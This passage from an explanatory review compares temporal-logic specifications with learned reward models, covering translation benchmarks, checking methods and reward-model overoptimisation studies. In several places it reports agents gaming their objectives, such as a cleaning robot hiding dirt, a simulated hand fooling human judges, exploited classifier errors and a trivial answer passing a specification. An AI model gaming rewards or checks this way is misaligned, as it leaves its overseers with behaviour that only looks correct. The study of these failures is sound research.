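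In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on two benchmarks, DeepSTL's own and STL-Bench. The requirements in STL-Bench come from six engineering fields, and many need unit conversions or arithmetic. They also trained a small model, also called ReasonSTL, to reason step by step and use tools for the calculations. In the table, an "exact match" has the same structure as the reference formula, apart from the order of clauses joined by "and" or "or", and the same numbers within a small tolerance. For the last column, people judged a random sample of 100 cases by their meaning.

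| System | DeepSTL benchmark, exact match | STL-Bench in English, exact match | STL-Bench in English, judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSTL | 20% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 22% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 57% | 31% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 26% | 53% |
| ReasonSTL | 81% (simpler version) | 51% | 53% |

ReasonSTL had almost twice as many exact matches on STL-Bench as Claude Opus 4.7, but the human judges rated them equally. This is probably because ReasonSTL was trained on STL-Bench's data and had learned its style, while Claude often wrote a correct formula in another form. The two systems scored 54% and 53% on about 200 requirements people had written without templates. Newer general models may do better, but at these rates a designer would have to check every formula.

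The general models often used operators the requirement did not call for, made conversion errors or chose the wrong measured quantity. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes two other typical errors. One requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions, and models often wrote "if neither condition holds, override is on" instead of "if override is on, neither condition holds". The reversed rule forces the override on in normal operation and permits it when it should be forbidden. Another requirement said that only the person who started a call could talk and that everyone else could only listen, and models often left out one half.

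*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested models on 5,900 pairs of English sentences and formulas, and found that they succeeded less often as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested. The length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether the instruction forbids the robot from entering a place, instead of generating free text. A program then assembles the formula from the answers. On one benchmark, this method made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate language model trained on the same data. The output is always a valid formula, but one wrong answer still changes its meaning.

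### Matching a reference and matching intent

Schön and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that a translation is equivalent to the formula the user intended. The intended formula cannot be observed, so benchmarks use a reference formula.

Sometimes the reference formula captures only one reasonable reading of a sentence. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, "Blue will turn on" was supposed to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some students wrote formulas that required the light to be off at first and then turn on. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes an instruction with two possible formulas, of which the researchers accepted the one that matched their own interpretation and counted the other as wrong.

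The reference formula can also be mistaken. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) covers translation into first-order logic, which has no temporal operators. The researchers examined 302 cases that two models had consistently got "wrong", and in 93 of them the reference was incorrect. For "Some musicians love music", the reference required only that something exist that loves music if it is a musician, which is true of anything that isn't a musician, such as a chair. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a benchmark sentence so garbled that nobody could work out its meaning, even with the reference formula.

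Such problems make translators look worse than they are, but the way researchers build benchmarks can make them look better than they are. For STL-Bench, Ye and colleagues started with each formula and had a language model describe it in English, so the description normally contains everything the formula needs. A designer starts with a goal instead, and may leave out an important part of it when describing it. For example, a perfect translation of "make every cell look clean" would still let the cleaning robot from the earlier experiment hide the dirt.

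### Checks before training

One way to check a translation is to turn the formula back into English and compare it with the original request. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses one prompt to get the English version from a language model and another to get ratings of how well the two sentences match in logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. This could catch an "always" that should be "eventually", or a deadline of 30 seconds instead of 30 minutes. But the method replaces predicates with placeholders, so the comparison cannot reveal a wrong threshold. It also cannot reveal a requirement missing from the original request.

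A person could compare the two sentences instead. Greenman and colleagues found lower error rates for reading, which gives this approach some support. However, participants in the capture-the-flag study did no better with English versions, so a person who reads the translation may still miss what it permits.

Satisfiability tests check whether any trajectory could satisfy a formula. *STLSat* (2026) presents an improved method for STL and notes that tests for vacuous or redundant clauses can use the same techniques. A satisfiability test would flag the impossible central region in the paper by Bozkurt and colleagues, but it would miss the printed toaster score because that score is too easy to satisfy.

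Of the formulas produced by the translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86.2% were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. At least two-thirds of the formulas that passed these three tests therefore had a different meaning from the reference.

Example trajectories can show that a formula does not mean what its writer intended. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates a trajectory satisfying a given formula so that the user can see whether it looks right. The researchers found the tool useful while writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations, even though they had a background in logic. They give no evidence of its usefulness beyond their own experience.

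Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use examples to find the formula. Their program lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit the user's answers so far. It then picks two formulas and a trajectory that satisfies only one of them, and asks whether that trajectory is acceptable, so the user never has to read a formula. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. When the user rejects "pick up, pick up, deliver", the program can discard the weaker rule that every pickup must be followed by a delivery at some point.

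The program identified the correct formula in all 36 test tasks. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more answers when trajectories could be any sequence of events, and 2.5 when they had to be possible in a particular environment. But the simulated user always labelled trajectories correctly. One wrong label from a person would eliminate the right formula. If a person mislabels 5% of trajectories independently, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 answers is 56%. The method also uses a logic without numerical thresholds or time windows. Adding them would greatly increase the number of candidate formulas.

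Hurley and colleagues suggest using the robustness score to choose the examples. A program could search for varied trajectories that barely satisfy the formula and show them to the designer. For the goal-and-obstacle task, one trajectory might pass the obstacle at 2.01 m, and the designer might realise this is too close. If the obstacle clause were missing, a trajectory might go straight through the obstacle. Hurley and colleagues have not tested whether people catch more errors this way.

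## How formulas compare with reward models learned from human judgments

People who struggle to write formulas could judge behaviour instead, and a model could learn the reward from their judgments. This requires no temporal logic and can capture qualities nobody knows how to measure. But the learned reward can be badly wrong about behaviour unlike anything the people judged, and heavy optimisation tends to produce such behaviour. Few experiments compare the two methods on the same task. In the closest comparison, a formula with learned weights and two ordinary preference models predicted people's choices between driving styles about equally well, but the preference models often favoured illegal driving.

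### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

In the usual method, a person sees two trajectories, a and b, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each trajectory a number, r(a) or r(b), and the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952 turns the difference into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to minimise the sum of −ln P over all comparisons, which makes people's choices as probable as possible.

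Suppose ten people compare the two trajectories from the goal-and-obstacle task. Both reach the goal, but one passes the obstacle at 2.5 m and the other at 1.5 m. If eight people prefer the wider pass, the best-fitting reward model gives that preference a probability of 80%, which requires a reward difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the reward is a weight times the closest distance to the obstacle, the weight must be 1.39 per metre.

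This model also ranks trajectories that nobody compared. An agent that never leaves its starting point, 6 m from the obstacle, gets a reward of 8.3, while the wider pass gets 3.5, so the model predicts that people would prefer the motionless agent over the wider pass 99% of the time. Both trajectories in the comparison reached the goal, so the data contained no evidence that reaching it matters. The designer included the goal in the formula, so the motionless agent gets a score of −7 from it.

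More varied comparisons would correct this error if the model also accounted for the distance to the goal. But the fitted rewards would still have no natural zero, because adding 100 to every reward leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A high reward therefore does not prove that a trajectory is acceptable, whereas a positive robustness score proves that a trajectory satisfies the formula.

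### Supplying and inspecting the objective

People who compare trajectories only have to recognise better behaviour, while the writer of a formula has to choose predicates, thresholds and time windows. The drawback of a learned reward model is the number of judgments it needs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models for language tasks were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Small models need far fewer. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, fitted models of driving preferences to a few dozen comparisons per person, though they report that even fifty could be overwhelming.

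Formulas are easier to inspect than learned reward models because a program can test a formula for contradictions or compare it with another one, although people read formulas badly, as the capture-the-flag experiments showed. A neural reward model has no clauses for a reviewer or a program to check, so people usually discover its mistakes from the behaviour it rewards. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, although nobody had asked for apologies.

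### Optimising against a fitted model

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary behaviour and still mislead an agent that optimises it heavily. In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model gives one of three answers to a question, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the true quality, plus 0.4 for an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, that only the third answer has. The rewards are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

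Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller λ means heavier optimisation.

| | Share of third answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so mild optimisation improves true quality. Heavy optimisation raises the reward further but concentrates on the rare answer that the model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model has to be reliable on the outputs that optimisation favours, and that good predictions on existing labels don't ensure this.

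Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. Because human judgments are expensive, they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" models learned from most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold reward. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from the original policy's. The gold reward followed one of two curves:

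- best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and its data. On the first curve, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. On the second, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but a penalty for moving away from the original policy had about the same effect as stopping training early.

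Removing the separate reward model does not prevent the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. Repeatedly collecting preferences and retraining helps. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduced over-optimisation from round to round but never eliminated it, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

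*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) measured how slowly extra data helps. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It tested the proxies on new prompts, with 8,192 candidate responses to each. The best gold reward that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy are stronger evidence that growth is slow than that it follows this exact curve.

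Their theory offers an explanation for the slow growth. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contains no information about the others. If the true rewards are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain from picking the best known response is at most √(2 ln(1 + 2M)) standard deviations. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2. The gain is also at most √(2K) standard deviations, where K is the KL divergence, so under the theory K should grow in proportion to ln M and no faster. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy. Aouad and colleagues also chose the amount of selection using the gold reward, which a real designer cannot do.

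In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. A larger judge trained on Reddit votes provided the reference ratings. In one run, the policy's reference rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual scale for such ratings, the version at the peak would beat the final version in about 85% of comparisons. Another policy, trained for the same time with a judge that had no training on story preferences, was rated 542, higher than the final version.

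Raychev and colleagues also found that training with more accurate judges often produced lower-rated policies. Judges trained to reason before answering agreed with the reference judge on fixed pairs of stories more often than judges trained to answer at once. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with judges that answered at once reached higher peak ratings from the reference judge. The reference judge is also a learned model, so its ratings may contain the same kind of errors. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy's highest-rated version opened with the same line. When a different judge compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from policies trained with judges that answered at once in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

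A formula has no fitting error of this kind, because nobody estimates it from a sample. The same scoring rules apply to strange and familiar trajectories, so there are no accidental overestimates for the optimiser to exploit. But a formula can leave out something that matters. A rule about varied opening lines would be easy to write once somebody had noticed the repetition, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a good story. More data reduces fitting error, but a person has to find an omission before it can be fixed. Heavy optimisation of a formula can therefore also lower the true quality of behaviour, as with the cleaning robot that hid the dirt. Nobody appears to have measured this decline for robustness scores the way Gao and colleagues did for reward models.

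### Formulas with learned weights

Some researchers have a person write the formula, then learn weights for its parts from preferences. Weighted STL multiplies each clause's margin by a positive weight before taking the minimum or maximum. A positive weight cannot change a margin's sign, so the weights never affect whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. They only change the ranking among trajectories that satisfy it and among those that violate it.

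Suppose trajectory P has a goal margin of 0.6 and an obstacle margin of 0.5, and trajectory Q has margins of 0.2 and 1.5. The ordinary score is the smaller margin, so P scores 0.5 and Q scores 0.2. A person might still prefer Q because it keeps further from the obstacle. A weight of 5 on the goal clause would match that preference, since it raises Q's score to 1.0 and leaves P's at 0.5.

In weighted signal temporal logic (STL), raising the weight on a satisfied goal can make it count for less. The score for a conjunction is the minimum of the clauses' weighted margins, so a satisfied clause with a high weight rarely sets it. A high weight on a violated clause makes its negative margin more negative, so the clause counts for more. Papers on weighted STL present the weights as readable measures of importance, but a reader has to know whether a clause is satisfied or violated to interpret its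 weight.

Karagulle and colleagues' driving study is the most direct comparison between formulas and preference models. They simulated 100 legal trajectories of a car approaching a stop sign and 100 of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario, eight people chose the trajectory they preferred in each of 50 pairs. The researchers then fitted a weighted formula for the traffic rule, a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine (a standard classifier) to each person's choices. The last two used frequency features of the trajectories plus the ordinary robustness score. The researchers fitted each model to 35 of the pairs and tested it on the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits.

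The last two columns of the table come from a further test using one participant's preferences at the stop sign. They give the share of cases in which each model ranked a legal trajectory above an illegal one.

| Model | Choices predicted, stop sign | Choices predicted, crossing | Legal preferred, after training on legal pairs only | Legal preferred, after adding 50 legal–illegal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
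| Weighted formula | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

The three models predicted people's choices about equally well, though the formula did slightly better at the crossing. On illegal trajectories, both preference models did worse than chance until they were trained on examples, a clear case of fitted models failing on unfamiliar behaviour. The formula was certain to score 100%, however, because the same formula defined which trajectories were illegal.

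A designer could get the same guarantee by rejecting every trajectory that violates the formula and ranking the rest with any preference model. The researchers did not test this combination, so their results support checking the rule separately from the preferences but don't show that weighted formulas are the best way to learn the preferences. The researchers also didn't train agents on any of the models, so nobody knows how the models would compare under optimisation.

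The guarantee takes priority over a person's preferences when the two conflict. Karagulle and colleagues note that drivers sometimes prefer a rolling stop, which is illegal. No weights can rank a rolling stop above a full stop, so the fitting procedure leaves that preference unmatched and matches as many others as it can.

The scoring also had a problem with the stop-sign rule. The rule requires the speed to equal zero, and the best possible margin for an equality is zero, so no trajectory could score above zero and the weights could not distinguish between legal trajectories. The researchers replaced the condition with a quantity that is plus infinity when the car is stopped and minus infinity otherwise. This works for ranking legal trajectories, but it would give no guidance as a training reward, because a car that nearly stops and a car that speeds past the sign would both score minus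 infinity.

In *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) asked which preferences the weights in weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL) can represent. They took the formula "x is at least 0 and y is at least 0" and four trajectories with margins of (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two weights, and varying that ratio produces only six of the 24 possible rankings. (The paper lists seven, but two of those are impossible and one possible ranking is missing.) No choice of weights ranks both lopsided trajectories, the first and last, above both balanced ones, so the formula can't represent that preference.

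Joining the formula with "or" to a copy of itself that has its own weights makes all 24 rankings possible. This does not change the formula's meaning, since "p or p" is the same as p. Joining the copies with "and" adds the same number of weights but no new rankings.

Weights can also fit chance patterns in the data. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) used a formula with five clauses to rank Formula 1 cars. The clauses covered laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car in front, lap times and pit stops. They fitted the weights to three years of races at Monza and tested them on the 2025 race. With cars that failed to start or finish included, the formula ordered 85.3% of pairs correctly on both the training and test data. Without the lap-time clause, accuracy rose to 90.2% on the training races but fell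 to 64.7% on the test race.

Much of the drop to 64.7% seems to come from overfitting, which the omission made easier. The researchers also tried a cruder method, which draws 10,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best. With that method, the shorter formula averaged 78.9% on the test race and the full one 78.8%. When the researchers excluded the cars that failed to start or finish, both formulas scored 81.7% on the test race.

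### Demonstrations and automatic preferences

Demonstrations are another source of human judgment. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour nearly optimal, so it works badly when the demonstrations are poor. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, used formulas to score and rank the demonstrations, and built a reward from the ranking. They report better results than maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a leading method, on grid worlds and standard simulated tasks.

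Their later work, *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), applies a related method to simulated robot arms and reports that it needs far fewer demonstrations than earlier methods. In these comparisons, the agents given formulas also learned from demonstrations. The results suggest that a formula adds useful information to demonstrations, but they can't show whether a formula alone would beat demonstrations alone.

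Demonstrations can also supply a formula's numbers. *Video2STL* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to generate specifications, then searches for thresholds and time windows that expert trajectories satisfy. These numbers reflect what the experts did, which may differ from what the task requires. If three experts passed a person at distances of 2.4, 2.9 and 3.1 m, the strictest minimum distance that fits all three is 2.4 m, but the data does not show that 2.2 m would be unsafe.

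Logic can also replace the human judge. In *RLAF* (2025), a finite-state automaton compares pieces of trajectories, for example by how many subtasks the agent has completed and how far it is from the next one. A reward model then learns from these automatic preferences. The paper reports that the method often outperforms reward machines and other methods based on temporal logic. However, learning a reward model reintroduces fitting error into a task that was already specified exactly, so the designer would still need to check the trained agent against the original specification.

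*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) applies the idea to a language model that writes instructions for self-driving cars. A program turns the instructions into controllers and checks them against 15 specifications. The researchers used this feedback to make about 3,000 preference examples and fine-tuned Llama2-7B on them without a separate reward model. They measured progress by the number of specifications satisfied, so a rule about collisions counts the same as any other. People contribute only by writing the specifications, so the preferences don't reflect anything the 15 rules leave out.

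### Predicates that need a classifier

"Handled gently" is harder to measure than "within 2 m". A designer could substitute a limit on grip force, but the robot might then hold a vase too lightly and drop it. The designer could instead collect videos, ask people which ones look gentle, and train a classifier on their answers. The formula could then require the classifier's gentleness rating to stay above 0.5 at all times. A positive score for this clause proves only that the rating stayed above 0.5. Because the classifier is a learned model of human judgment, an agent can exploit its errors as it would those of any other reward model.

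Temporal operators can make a classifier's errors worse. Suppose a classifier wrongly reports "the robot is holding the cup" in 1% of video frames. A single such frame is enough to satisfy "Eventually, the robot is holding the cup". If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 frames is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The real figure would be lower, because errors usually cluster in neighbouring frames. But training on the score pushes the agent toward positions that fool the classifier, as the simulated hand fooled its human judges. Joining the learned clause with "and" to a rule based on measured collisions limits the damage, because a high rating from the classifier cannot make up for a crash.

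In *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering*, Goel, Sharan and colleagues (2026) used predicates of this kind to train a vision-language model to answer questions about long videos by searching for relevant clips. For each question, a language model writes a temporal-logic formula and a second model grades it. For example, for a question about what a woman places on top after she has poured hot water and spooned yogurt into a bowl, the formula's predicates are the woman, pouring water, spooning yogurt and adding a strawberry.

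A learned video model decides whether each predicate appears in the clips the agent has found. The reward is 0.7 for a correct answer plus 0.3 times the share of predicates found, so an agent that finds three of the four and answers correctly gets 0.925. The agent may search for a later event first, so the reward ignores the order of events, and the temporal operators have no direct effect on it. Although its predicates come from a formula, the reward is not a robustness score.

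Accuracy on a single attempt rose by up to 8% over models without this training. The trained models also had search tools and a reward for correct answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the checklist's contribution. Under the checklist, an extra clip can add a predicate but never remove one, so an agent could raise this part of its reward by collecting more clips until the video model makes a mistake in its favour.

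*STeP* (2026) avoids much of this risk. Its vision-language agent writes formulas for a robot's planner, but it has to pick predicates from a fixed library of measurable functions. For goals that the library does not cover, it has a general predicate for reaching a position. This restriction keeps the scoring explicit but leaves out qualities like gentleness that have no function in the library. Some runtime monitors also use learned perception. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) uses camera images to check STL formulas about past events. Mistakes can cause missed warnings or false alarms, but the monitored agent has not learned to cause them because it has not trained against the monitor.

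### Language-model agents

No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model agent by reinforcement learning on an STL robustness score. The closest work uses the scores or formulas in other ways.

*Logic-VLA* (2026) gives an STL formula to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The part of the model that reads the formula first learns to predict robustness scores, so that it picks up the effect of thresholds and time windows. The robot gets no reward for raising the score. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) also gives the robot a temporal-logic formula instead of a sentence as its instruction.

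Other work applies temporal logic to a language model's own reasoning or plans. *Confidence over Time* (2026) treats a model's confidence at each step of its reasoning as a trajectory and computes robustness scores for patterns such as confidence staying above a threshold. The paper mentions training objectives as a possible use. A model trained this way could raise its score by sounding sure of wrong answers, unless the reward also depended on whether the answers were correct. In *LogicGuard* (2025), a language model writes temporal-logic constraints that guide another model's planning, to make its plans safe and more efficient.

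The gap may exist partly because many requirements on language-model agents have no natural margin. "Always run the tests before submitting the code" is a temporal rule, but the agent either ran the tests or did not. Because such a predicate can only be true or false, the robustness score can't measure by how much the agent met or broke the rule. Deadlines, spending limits and the number of files changed do have margins, so a formula about them could give a graded score.

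For language models, tests and proof checkers are more common explicit objectives than robustness scores. Goel and colleagues credit unit tests and formal symbolic rules with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, while a test suite can give partial credit for the share of tests passed. Neither needs to be fitted to human judgments, so neither has the fitting error of a learned reward model. Tests and specifications can still omit important requirements, as in the Dafny task where returning zero satisfied the specification. Hidden tests like SpecRL's reduce that risk. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, whereas a positive robustness score shows only that one trajectory satisfies the formula.
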